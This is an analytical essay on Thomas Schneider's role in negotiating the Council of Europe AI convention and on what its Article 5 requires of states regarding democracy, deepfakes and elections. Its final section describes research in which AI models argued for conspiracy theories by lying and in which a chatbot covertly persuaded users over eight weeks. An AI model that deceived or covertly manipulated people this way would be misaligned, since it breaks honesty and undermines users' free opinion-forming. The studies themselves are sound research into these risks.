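# Thomas Schneider on AI, democracy and the rule of law in the Council of Europe's AI convention

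## Who Thomas Schneider is, and why the treaty covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights

The first legally binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". It requires the states that join it to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with all three, from the systems' design to their retirement. The Council of Europe, which sponsored the treaty, is an organisation of 46 European states founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat, chaired the negotiation and has since promoted the treaty at meetings from Luxembourg to Delhi.

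Schneider has the rank of ambassador and runs international relations at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, a job he shared with a co-director by 2026. He speaks as an economist when he argues with lawyers, and he came to AI from internet governance. According to an OECD biography, he chaired the governmental committee of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, from 2014 to 2017, and then chaired the Council of Europe's steering committee on media for two years.

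The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), the Council of Europe body that negotiated the treaty, elected Schneider chair at its first meeting, in Rome on 4–6 April 2022 (Council of Europe, *List of Decisions*, 2022). He kept the post until the meeting of 17–19 September 2024, two weeks after the treaty opened for signature. At that meeting the members chose Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish professor of constitutional law, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair (Council of Europe, *List of Decisions*, 2024). The CAI's mandate expired at the end of 2025. Its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), held its first plenary in April 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Chair of the CDNET* lists the same chair and vice-chair.

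At its Rome session, the committee told Schneider, as chair, to prepare the first draft of the treaty, which went out on 30 June 2022. Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, a profile from early 2024, cites a report by the news site Euractiv in which unnamed sources accused the chair and the secretariat of pushing the arguments of the United States and other observer countries. Campaign groups also objected that governments did the drafting behind closed doors. Schneider replied that all sides accused him of neglecting their position, and that he acted as a moderator who was not allowed to express an opinion. In keeping with that role, his statements from those years mostly describe what he thought the delegations could agree on, and contain rather little theory of his own.

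### From feasibility study to treaty

The work began on 11 September 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, the body through which member governments take the Council's decisions, set up an ad hoc committee to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Schneider sat on its bureau. The ad hoc committee delivered a feasibility study in December 2020 and a list of possible elements for a treaty a year later. The CAI took over on 1 January 2022. Its terms of reference left open whether the result should be legally binding, and at the Rome meeting the members unanimously recommended a binding treaty that states outside Europe could also join.

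Negotiations on the text started in January 2023. The CAI missed its deadline of 15 November that year by four months and settled the text on 14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, which is why Schneider often calls it the Vilnius Convention. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists those who signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States, and the European Union on behalf of its 27 members. A signature signals intent, but a state or the EU becomes a party, with duties under the treaty, only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force.

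The EU and 11 other states joined the 46 member states in the negotiations. The 11 were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay, Argentina, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The EU and these states could speak but not vote. Schneider defended their presence, arguing that most AI systems come from countries outside the EU, and many from outside Europe. Their presence made drafting harder because the text had to suit legal systems with little in common, several of which had no AI legislation.

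The treaty is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves each state to choose how to meet them. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, explained the idea in June 2024 at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance. In the machine transcript, Digital Watch's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024), he compares the treaty to a rule that you need a cat to catch mice, whatever the cat's colour or tail length.

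In the explanatory report, the treaty's official but non-binding commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that states may "adopt or maintain" measures to carry out the treaty, so a government that judges its existing laws sufficient can keep them. Administrative guidance, court rulings and agreements with industry also count as measures, and the measures should be stronger when the harm is more severe or more likely. At the same EuroDIG session, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding treaty adds if states have that much freedom. Fairchild answered that a partial solution is better than none.

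### Three aims from the Council's own mandate

The simplest reason the treaty covers democracy and the rule of law is that the Council of Europe exists to promote them. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), which sets out the committee's terms of reference, required the committee to work from the organisation's "standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and to produce something "conducive to innovation". The 2019 mandate of the preparatory committee used almost the same three-part phrase. The organisation had settled on three aims instead of one before the first draft existed, so nobody negotiating in 2023 had to argue for them.

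The mandate also explains why the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market side of AI, since the drafters confined it to questions within the Council's remit. In Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), another machine transcript, Schneider tells the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024 that governments created the Council after the Second World War to make peace last by securing the three aims, and that it has "no economic component". At EuroDIG, Hernández Ramos said that in his view the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, the AI Act, was mainly concerned with fundamental rights, so the Council still had to address democracy.

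### "The rule of algorithm"

The treaty's inherited mandate does not by itself show that AI threatens human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Schneider's longest argument that it does is in *Protecting human rights and democracy in the era of AI* (2023), a magazine article he wrote during the negotiation. He complained that public debate focused on the economics of AI, while the more serious questions arose where AI systems assist or replace human decision-makers in public administration, the courts and essential private services. He warned of an undemocratic world "governed by the rule of algorithm rather than the rule of law".

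Schneider used "the rule of law" to mean that government and private actors must answer to the law, that the law must be clear and public, that officials must make, apply and enforce it fairly, and that everyone must have access to impartial dispute resolution. He then named the drafting of laws, public administration and the courts as areas where AI could weaken these requirements.

The slogan is better than the explanation, which goes little further. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), the work of the preparatory committee, explains more clearly how AI can threaten democracy and the rule of law. Many AI systems are opaque even to the people who built them, and many people are involved in making and running each one, so it is hard to establish who is responsible when a decision goes wrong. That undermines the first of Schneider's requirements. A citizen who cannot learn why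 an application was rejected also has little to put before a judge, which undermines the last. Even a system with an error rate close to zero still wrongs thousands of people when it is applied to millions.

By November 2024, Schneider was separating the three kinds of risk more clearly. *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Schneider, 2024), a set of slides for a conference on criminal procedure, lists discrimination and privacy under human rights; liability, the judicial system and redress under the rule of law; and personalisation and manipulation under democracy. Each entry is a few words long and ends in a question mark.

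He has been just as consistent about the treaty's limits. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, the record of a 2024 event held by the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him as saying that the negotiators set out "not to reinvent the wheel". They wanted existing human rights and protections for democracy and the rule of law to apply wherever people use AI. He compared AI to engines. No country has a single engine law; countries regulate drivers and roads, and protect the people an engine might hurt, according to what the engine is for. On that view, it makes more sense to base a treaty on the things it should protect, in this case human rights, democracy and the rule of law, than on a list of technologies.

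### Harm without a victim

A distinction drawn by the legal scholar Smuha (2021) in *Beyond the individual* helps explain why the treaty also covers democracy and the rule of law, even if it creates no new rights. She divides the harms of AI into individual, collective and societal ones. In an example from LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023), a person wrongly prosecuted after a biased face-recognition match suffers an individual harm. A collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group that shares some trait. A societal harm, such as damage to the democratic process or the rule of law, goes beyond that sum. Smuha argues that legal tools built for individual and collective harms do not always suit societal ones.

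Suppose judges across a country come to rely on one program to summarise evidence and suggest sentences. Every defendant still gets a judge and a hearing, and few could prove that their sentence would have been different without the program. But the company that adjusts the program influences thousands of judgments, which makes the courts as a whole less independent. Similarly, automated messages that shift an election by one percentage point damage the result without depriving any voter of a vote.

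Both examples are hard to address through human rights law because someone generally has to bring a claim. The European Court of Human Rights hears an individual's case only if that person claims to be the victim of a violation. One government may bring a case against another without such a victim, but governments seldom choose to.

A serious objection is that existing human rights law already protects democracy and the rule of law. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees free expression and a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and its first protocol obliges the states that have ratified it to hold free elections. A government that let a program convict people, or used one to rig a vote, would be in breach with or without an AI treaty. The Council's own preparatory committee noted in the feasibility study that existing human rights instruments apply whatever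 the technology, and it recommended new law only to fill gaps.

Much of the objection holds. In his 2023 article, Schneider listed the democratic processes at risk as elections and the individual rights of assembly, association, opinion and information. Hernández Ramos looked for one principle that would protect democracy from AI and chose autonomy, which also belongs to individuals. If the treaty's negotiators described threats to democracy largely as threats to rights, then democracy and the rule of law, as aims in the treaty's title, overlap heavily with human rights.

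Including democracy and the rule of law adds a duty that the rights do not supply, which is to look for damage before anyone can sue over it. According to the treaty's explanatory report, each state should start by assessing the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and should consider whether AI could affect the integrity of democratic processes or the trust between citizens and government. A state can do this without identifying a victim. Smuha wanted to go further and give people access to justice without having to demonstrate individual harm, whereas the remedies Schneider described in 2023 were for victims of human rights violations. The wider framing gives governments a way to act on threats to elections or courts, but no new legal claim to citizens who are worried about them.

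Other laws have not closed the gap either. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, Heidi Lund argues that the EU's rules, among the most advanced anywhere, miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society because they concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm.

Schneider has not developed the case much beyond his 2023 article. His remarks at the Internet Governance Forum were about the Council's history. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, he recommended the treaty to all countries that value human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and called its principles simple and clear, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He did not explain there why the three belong together. Later that year, at a UN-backed forum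 in Geneva, he focused on practical implementation, according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026).

At EuroDIG, Schneider acknowledged that the treaty is much more specific on human rights than on democracy. His idea of applying existing protections works well for human rights, which have treaties, courts and decades of judgments behind them, but there is far less to apply for democracy. Fairchild recalled that the delegations understood human rights well, but that things "fell off fairly quickly" once they asked what upholding democracy would mean in law, such as whether it meant protecting parliament or the offices that oversee privacy. He said they had few precedents and no common understanding to draw on, so they had to work from basic principles.

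## What Article 5 requires states to do

The delegations put their basic principles on democracy into the two sentences of Article 5. In the final text, published as treaty no. 225 (Council of Europe, 2024), the first sentence deals mainly with institutions such as parliaments and courts, and the second mainly with processes such as elections and public debate. Each sentence requires parties to have "measures" in place but doesn't specify any.

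### Institutions and processes

Paragraph 1 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI systems to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness" of democratic institutions and processes. It gives as examples the independence of judges, access to justice, and the separation of powers between parliament, government and courts. All three involve the courts, so the paragraph is more specific about the rule of law than about parliaments or political parties. It would cover a justice ministry that used an AI system to steer awkward cases towards friendly judges.

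It is harder to tell whether Article 5 covers a sentencing program that unintentionally makes judges less independent. To "use" a system "to undermine" the courts sounds deliberate, and the text leaves open whether an unintended effect counts.

Paragraph 2 is wider. It requires each party to have measures that seek to protect "its democratic processes" wherever people design, build, run or retire AI systems, so it can cover how a company designs a news feed as well as the messages a campaign sends through it. The paragraph mentions people's fair access to public debate, their participation in it, and their ability to form opinions freely.

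The word "its" in paragraph 2 limits the duty to a party's own democracy, so the paragraph does not oblige a state to stop a firm on its territory from meddling in a neighbour's election. Paragraph 1 does not contain the word "its", so it is easier to argue that paragraph 1 covers such a case.

### "Adopt or maintain" and "seek to"

Both paragraphs use the word "shall", so the duty on each party is binding. The phrase "adopt or maintain", which lets a government keep its existing laws, appears throughout most of the treaty and is not specific to democracy.

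The phrase "seek to" sets Article 5 apart from the treaty's human rights provision, Article 4, which requires measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with a party's human rights obligations. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe describes those obligations as obligations of result, which means that a state may choose its methods but has to achieve the outcome. The commentary on Article 5 contains no such statement. The natural reading is that Article 5 creates an obligation of means. On that reading, a state breaks the treaty if it has no measures, or measures so weak that nobody could honestly say they were meant to protect the vote, but not merely because a forgery swings its election.

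The same words appeared in another clause proposed during the negotiation, under which governments would "seek to ensure" adequate measures for private companies. Swissinfo reported on the clause in early 2024 and took the wording to mean that nobody could enforce the measures. That criticism would be too harsh for Article 5, which requires states to have measures even though it doesn't require those measures to succeed.

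Enforcement is still weak. The treaty creates no court, but each party must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home. Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of those that have joined, within two years and periodically after that.

### The official commentary

Seven paragraphs of the explanatory report deal with Article 5. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) treats the report as a supplementary aid to interpretation, so a court may consult it but does not have to follow it.

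The commentary begins with AI's possible benefits, then discusses the threats at greater length. AI could help citizens understand politics and join in debate, make online information more reliable, and bring representatives closer to the people they represent. But people could also use it to spread disinformation and misinformation, make prejudiced decisions about individuals, influence court rulings, or carry out unlawful surveillance that discourages protest and free speech. The drafters also worried about manipulative content selection and the exclusion of under-represented people from democratic life. They cited no evidence for these benefits or threats in these paragraphs, and qualified nearly every sentence with "could" or "potential".

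More useful to a government is a list of eight things that parties "may wish to focus" on when they consider the risks of AI:

- the separation of powers
- checks and balances between the branches of government, including oversight of the executive
- the distribution of power between national, regional and local government, where a country has one
- political pluralism, including independent media, competing parties and fair access to public debate
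- free and fair elections, and other ways of taking part in politics
- majority rule that respects the rights of political minorities
- the rule of law and access to justice
- the independence of judges

Elections appear in this optional list but not in Article 5 itself.

The drafters conceded that "democratic institutions and processes" has no commonly agreed definition. They wrote that the phrase refers to systems of government with the basic features "common to all democratic countries". This is circular, because a reader must already know which countries are democratic to identify those features. The circularity probably does little harm in an easy case such as a rigged count, but the definition would not help settle a dispute over whether a government's control of the media regulator is democratic.

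The commentary explains that opinions matter because democracy assumes people have agency, the capacity to form an opinion and act on it, and influence, the capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf. AI can strengthen or weaken both. For the public sector, the drafters suggested protective measures such as cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and steps against misinformation and disinformation.

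They then added that Article 5 is not meant to "create, reduce, extend or otherwise modify" existing standards on any human right, including freedom of expression, and gave political advertising as an example. A government therefore cannot cite Article 5 as new grounds for removing political speech, and a country whose constitution protects a good deal of false political speech does not have to change that to join.

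### The articles that support Article 5

Some of the more practical duties are in other parts of the treaty. Article 8 requires parties to have adequate transparency requirements for AI, including for identifying AI-generated content. It uses "to ensure" without "seek to", which makes this duty firmer than the one on elections. The explanatory report mentions labelling and watermarking, which usually means embedding a recognisable signature in AI output. Both are subject to the availability and "proven effectiveness" of the technology. This condition is sensible, but a reluctant government could use it as a reason to wait.

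Under Article 16, parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. This helps with the sentencing program because the duty depends on actual and potential impacts, not on anyone's purpose. Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with "the functioning of democracy". Each party decides what is incompatible, and may decide that a measure milder than a ban is enough.

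Article 19 asks parties to seek to ensure, "as appropriate", that the public can discuss important questions about AI. The drafters suggested surveys, public hearings and citizen juries, among other methods, and left each government to choose the topics and frequency. Article 20 requires parties to encourage digital literacy in all parts of the population, which could include teaching people what AI systems can and cannot do. Literacy is the measure least likely to conflict with free expression, but it works slowly and doesn't help a voter who needs to judge a recording today.

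### What changed between the drafts

The strongest language on democracy appeared in drafts of the treaty that Schneider prepared as chair, with the secretariat. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated January, required an official risk assessment before and during any use of AI to write or revise laws on the roles of the government, the judiciary and other democratic institutions. It also required parties to take account of public and private bodies whose AI systems help shape public debate. Both provisions had been removed by July.

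The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) still obliged parties to take "the necessary measures to ensure" that nobody used AI to undermine democratic institutions. An asterisk beside the article shows that Schneider and the secretariat had proposed it and that the committee had not yet discussed it. The delegations therefore softened wording that he had helped propose. Schneider saw himself as a moderator, so the draft is weak evidence of what he personally wanted.

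The softer verbs were in place by December. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has square brackets around words that the delegations had yet to settle. The Committee of Ministers sent the March 2024 text to the Council's parliamentary assembly as the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The wording of Article 5 in that text is almost identical to the current version.

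| Subject | July 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 and final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic institutions | "necessary measures to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine them | measures that "seek to ensure" this; access to justice added | as in December |
| Forming opinions | decisions "free from undue influence or manipulation" | similar words, in brackets | ability to "freely form opinions" |
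| AI-generated content | no provision | detection and transparency, in brackets, "in view of Article 5" | identification, under Article 8, with no mention of Article 5 |
| Accountability | for violations of human rights | undecided between human rights alone and all three aims | for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Bans | set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban | the same, in brackets | assess the need for one |
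| Private companies | no distinction between public and private | three competing options | each party chooses how to deal with them |

The change from "ensure" to "seek to ensure" is the most serious loss, followed by the weaker duty on bans. Removing "manipulation" matters less than it seems to, because one bracketed version from December would have covered only "harmful and malicious external" influence, which might have left out a government that manipulated its own citizens. "Freely form opinions" doesn't have that gap, but it gives regulators less guidance because it doesn't describe any particular conduct.

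The final text improves on earlier drafts in some ways. It extends accountability to damage to democracy and includes a duty on AI-generated content that the July draft lacked. A late edit also strengthened the rules on risk. In the March draft, measures under Article 16 "should" include monitoring and documentation. The final text drops "should", so the "shall" at the start of the sentence applies to the whole list.

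Two other proposals, both bracketed in the December draft (Council of Europe, 2023), failed. One was an article on protecting whistleblowers, and the other was a sentence that would have made governments consider the results of public consultations when they set AI policy. Whistleblower protection appears only as a suggestion in the explanatory report.

The Council of Europe's own specialists on democracy, the European Committee on Democracy and Governance (CDDG), had wanted much more. In its *Comments of the CDDG on the consolidated working draft* (2023), the committee asked for separate articles on democracy and the rule of law. The democracy article would have named "regular, free and fair elections", and the rule of law article would have barred officials from defending a decision solely on the ground that an AI system had produced it. The negotiators kept a single article. The committee's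 list of democratic features and its point about agency and influence reappear almost unchanged in the explanatory report, which is not binding.

Stoyanova concludes from the published drafts that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. It is hard to say which governments were responsible. She asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory papers and learned in April 2025 that these papers and the states' positions were not public.

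### Private companies

The January 2023 draft covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The United States proposed leaving the private sector out of the binding rules. According to Swissinfo, Canada, Japan and Britain agreed, arguing that such treaties traditionally protect citizens from the state, not from other private parties. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank that followed the talks, replied that with AI the greatest threat comes from companies. He argued that if the treaty left them out, firms could spread deepfakes and disinformation without consequences.

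Schneider responded to this criticism in a February 2024 interview with the Italian news agency ANSA. He said that countries have "many different approaches to, and traditions for," regulating the private sector, and that the treaty, unlike the EU's AI Act, is addressed only to states. These differences explain why the delegations could not agree on one set of rules for companies. But Rotenberg's objection still stands, because a treaty addressed to states can require them to regulate companies.

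Article 3(1)(b) of the final text requires every party to address the risks that private actors' AI activities pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations, including Article 5, to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, but parties may use administrative or even voluntary measures. Stoyanova finds the two routes hard to tell apart in practice, since both leave the content of the rules to national law.

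Rotenberg therefore identified the danger correctly but was only partly right about the outcome. A state breaches the treaty if it ignores private deepfakes altogether, but it may well comply by relying on a voluntary industry code, even though a firm that ignores the code may face no consequences.

The Council's parliamentary assembly (PACE) was also dissatisfied. It welcomed the draft before its adoption but regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. Its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir, wanted member states to apply the treaty in full to private actors when they ratified it, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would lead the others to do the same.

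### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting "its national security interests", whether an agency or a company carries them out. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. ANSA quotes Schneider as calling such exemptions "sensitive but sometimes necessary", even in democracies.

The exemption comes with the understanding that the activities comply with international law and respect the party's "democratic institutions and processes". One of the December proposals was tighter. It covered only "essential" security interests, a word the final text omits. It applied only "if" the activities met the conditions, which the final text replaces with "with the understanding that". It also required respect for democratic institutions in general, not only the party's own.

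The treaty exempts national defence unconditionally, although other international law still applies to it. The drafters took the wording of this exemption from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Research is exempt as long as the system is not yet available for use and the testing could not interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, a laboratory can build a voice-cloning system without falling under the treaty, but the treaty would apply if it tested how well the system persuades real voters during a campaign.

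### A faked recording two days before a vote

Suppose that two days before a parliamentary election in a country that is party to the treaty, an AI-generated recording spreads in which a candidate seems to admit taking bribes.

Whoever made the recording, the treaty offers little help in those two days. It sets no deadline for a response and gives nobody the power to take the recording down, so any fast remedy must already exist in national law. The forger is unlikely to label the recording as a forgery, and a watermark helps only if the system's developer built one in, the forger failed to remove it and someone checks for it.

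If a ministry made the recording, the treaty applies in full. The state must have measures that seek to prevent this use of AI, must hold those responsible to account, and should have considered the risk beforehand. A government could not plausibly claim to be seeking to protect the vote if one of its ministries was forging evidence against a candidate.

A state has the same obligations if it hires a contractor to forge the recording, because the treaty covers private actors who work on a public authority's behalf. This is less clear if the contractor was hired to make public health advertisements and forged the recording on its own initiative. Stoyanova notes that the meaning of acting on behalf of the state is open to dispute, and the state could reasonably reply that the contractor was acting for itself.

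A private campaign firm has no direct obligations under the treaty. The state has to address the risk, and what happens to the firm depends on the route the state has declared and the laws it has passed. The firm could face prosecution under election law or a complaint under a voluntary code. The same normally holds if the firm's client is the governing party rather than the government, since a political party is not usually a public authority. A government with bad intentions could therefore distance itself from the work by having its party hire the firm.

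If an intelligence service made the recording, the state will probably invoke national security. This argument is weak if the recording targeted an election at home, because a service that forges evidence against a candidate does not respect its own country's democratic institutions. The treaty's phrase "with the understanding that" leaves some doubt about whether such a breach brings the service back under the treaty, but the drafters wrote in the explanatory report that security activities "must" respect democratic processes, which favours the stricter reading. The state has a better case if the service targeted an election abroad. The treaty mentions respect only for a state's own institutions, and although the explanatory report refers more loosely to those of "the Parties", the country whose voters heard the forgery would do better to rely on other international law.

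## What Schneider has said about generative AI, disinformation and elections

In 2023, Schneider promised that the treaty would deal with the kind of threat posed by a forged recording released shortly before a vote. About a year later, after the text had been adopted, he publicly asked whether a treaty should prescribe how states respond to disinformation at all.

### Deepfakes and microtargeting

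In his 2023 magazine article, Schneider wrote that the treaty would address, in particular, the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. He named deepfakes and microtargeting, the use of voter data to tailor political messages to small groups or individuals. He also listed more direct interference with free expression, assembly and the forming of opinions. He wrote that the treaty would contain "legally binding obligations" for its parties to provide "effective protection" against all of these.

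About half of that came true. Article 5 is binding and covers the forming of opinions, but it doesn't mention deepfakes or microtargeting, and the words "seek to" make it weaker than a requirement of effective protection. The treaty's closest provision to a rule on deepfakes is the duty in Article 8 on identifying AI-generated content. It has no similar provision for microtargeting, although its general duty to protect personal data would cover some of the information that campaigns use.

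Schneider's promise matched the stronger wording of the working draft then on the Council's website. But the committee had not yet discussed that wording, so he told readers that the treaty "will" contain something the delegations had not agreed to.

### A "clear signal" about bans

On 23 February 2024, three weeks before the negotiators settled the text, ANSA reported that the Council of Europe was calling for a global ban on AI practices that undermine democracy, from the amplification of disinformation to mass surveillance. The agency attributed this to Schneider, but it quoted only the words "clear signal" from him on the subject, and the ban is its paraphrase. He was far more guarded than that paraphrase in the full sentences ANSA quoted, which described a debate over how far the treaty could oblige states to regulate companies and how much it should leave to their discretion.

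The adopted treaty does not ban such practices. Like the draft under discussion in February, it leaves any bans to the states. If Schneider meant only that the treaty would signal disapproval of these practices, the final text arguably does that, but readers who took ANSA's opening line literally would have expected much more.

A ban on particular practices would have been consistent with his earlier views. In the 2023 article he rejected calls to halt AI technology as a whole, arguing that "the genie is out of the bottle", but he wanted protection from abuse.

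The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises governments on constitutional law, has since recommended banning political deepfakes. Its *Report on freedom of expression, prohibition of hate speech* repeats the recommendation that they "should be prohibited and sanctioned". The Commission defines them as deceptive AI-generated content distributed to influence an election or to infringe voters' freedom to make informed decisions. A party to the treaty may follow that advice, within the limits of free expression, but Article 5 does not require it to.

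### Who decides what is true?

Schneider spoke most frankly about the problem on 19 June 2024, a month after the treaty's adoption, when he moderated the EuroDIG panel in Vilnius. In the machine transcript published by Digital Watch, he calls the convention "much more specific on human rights than on democracy" and reminds the audience that disinformation had come top in a live poll of their concerns. He says many people had expected the treaty to protect democracy from the problems AI raises.

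Near the end, Schneider returned to the subject. He said human rights were easy to talk about, but a binding convention on democracy raised the question of what counts as false information or disinformation. He asked whether anyone really wanted a treaty that obliged states to regulate the media by law on what is true. He admitted that he was simplifying. He said the EU had some laws that went in that direction, but in Switzerland the state could not possibly tell the media what is right or wrong. He called this a key unsolved question.

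Fairchild replied that the delegations had no common understanding of what upholding democracy means in law, which helps explain why Article 5 is so general. He also mentioned a slower parallel project, HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, was working on it, and Canada had contributed a case study of AI in its immigration department. Governments may learn a good deal about biased decisions from such a case, but it has little to do with elections.

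Hernández Ramos made the better legal argument, though he had only a few seconds to answer. He said that states perhaps don't need to regulate the media, but they do need to make sure that people can form opinions freely. Binding general principles can do this if judges apply them case by case, because it is easier to recognise a particular deepfake than to write a rule that covers all of them.

A court can establish whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording, but only if somebody brings a case and national law gives the judge a rule to apply. Article 5 of the convention is addressed to states, so it gives the candidate no claim of her own. The ruling may also come after the vote. Schneider's approach works best where a country already has an election court that can decide within hours.

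Schneider's question also combines two different tasks. Few democrats would want a ministry to rule on whether a politician's claim about immigration is true. But governments can regulate deepfakes and microtargeting, the two practices he named in 2023, without such a ruling, because they would only need to decide whether a recording is genuine or whether a party may use medical data to choose its audience. The worry about state-approved truth therefore explains why the treaty contains no duty to suppress disinformation, but not why it omits microtargeting. The disagreement among delegations that Fairchild described is a likelier reason for that omission. The delegations did agree on a provision about the origin of content, since Article 8 doesn't require anyone to judge whether the content is true.

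### Faster lawmaking and better representation

By 2026 Schneider no longer chaired the committee and was more ready to give his own opinions. In *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), he said that lawmaking had become too slow for technological change. According to the machine-translated English version, he also thought that the political groupings that emerged with industrialisation, such as employees, farmers and Christian conservatives, reflected people's lives less and less. He said democracies had to find new ways to represent a changing population, including across national borders, and to adapt their rules faster, "possibly with the help of AI".

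Schneider's concern here is weakness in the institutions themselves, which AI might help repair, whereas his earlier statements were about people using AI to damage democracy. He did not say which tasks he would give to AI or how a parliament would check the results.

Article 5 does little for a reformer of this kind, because it protects democratic institutions from damage but does not oblige any state to modernise them. If a parliament did use AI to speed up its work, the general duty to assess risks under Article 16 would apply. The January 2023 draft had a stricter rule on using AI to write laws about democratic institutions, but the negotiators dropped it. In the interview, Schneider did not address how speeding up parliament's work could leave the public less time to find out about a bill and object to it, although Article 5 is meant to protect that debate.

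### What happened in the 2023 and 2024 elections

Schneider did not cite evidence in any of these statements that AI had changed the result of an election, and there was little such evidence for the period in which he was negotiating. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the research on the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They concluded that other influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, had mattered much more than the flood of effective AI forgeries that commentators had predicted.

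Their explanation is largely that voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in American general elections, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine further experiments gave the same result. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. Even a more convincing fake still has to reach voters, who have little attention to spare and mostly settled loyalties.

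That is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it has limits. Much of the research the review draws on concerns advertisements and other one-way messages, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. And a deepfake could ruin a candidate in a local race without showing up in a study of national results.

Simon and Altay also warn that preoccupation with AI distracts from other threats to elections, such as the intimidation of election officials and rules that keep people from voting. Article 5 can help with those only if someone uses AI to carry them out.

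### Persuasion by chatbot

Later experiments give more reason for concern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

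The debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the proposal, compared with a non-political chat. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters.

The models won mainly by producing more text. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner gave them false information.

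Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested falsehood more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theory, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. A state could count such a safeguard among its measures under Article 5 without policing what citizens say. However, the company would then decide what is accurate instead of the government, which would still concern some people.

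How much this would matter in an election is uncertain. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A short-lived effect could still help a campaign in its final week, but voters would have to sit through a long political conversation, and the participants in this study had signed up for paid research.

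A chatbot that people already use for other things could try to persuade them without having to recruit them first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

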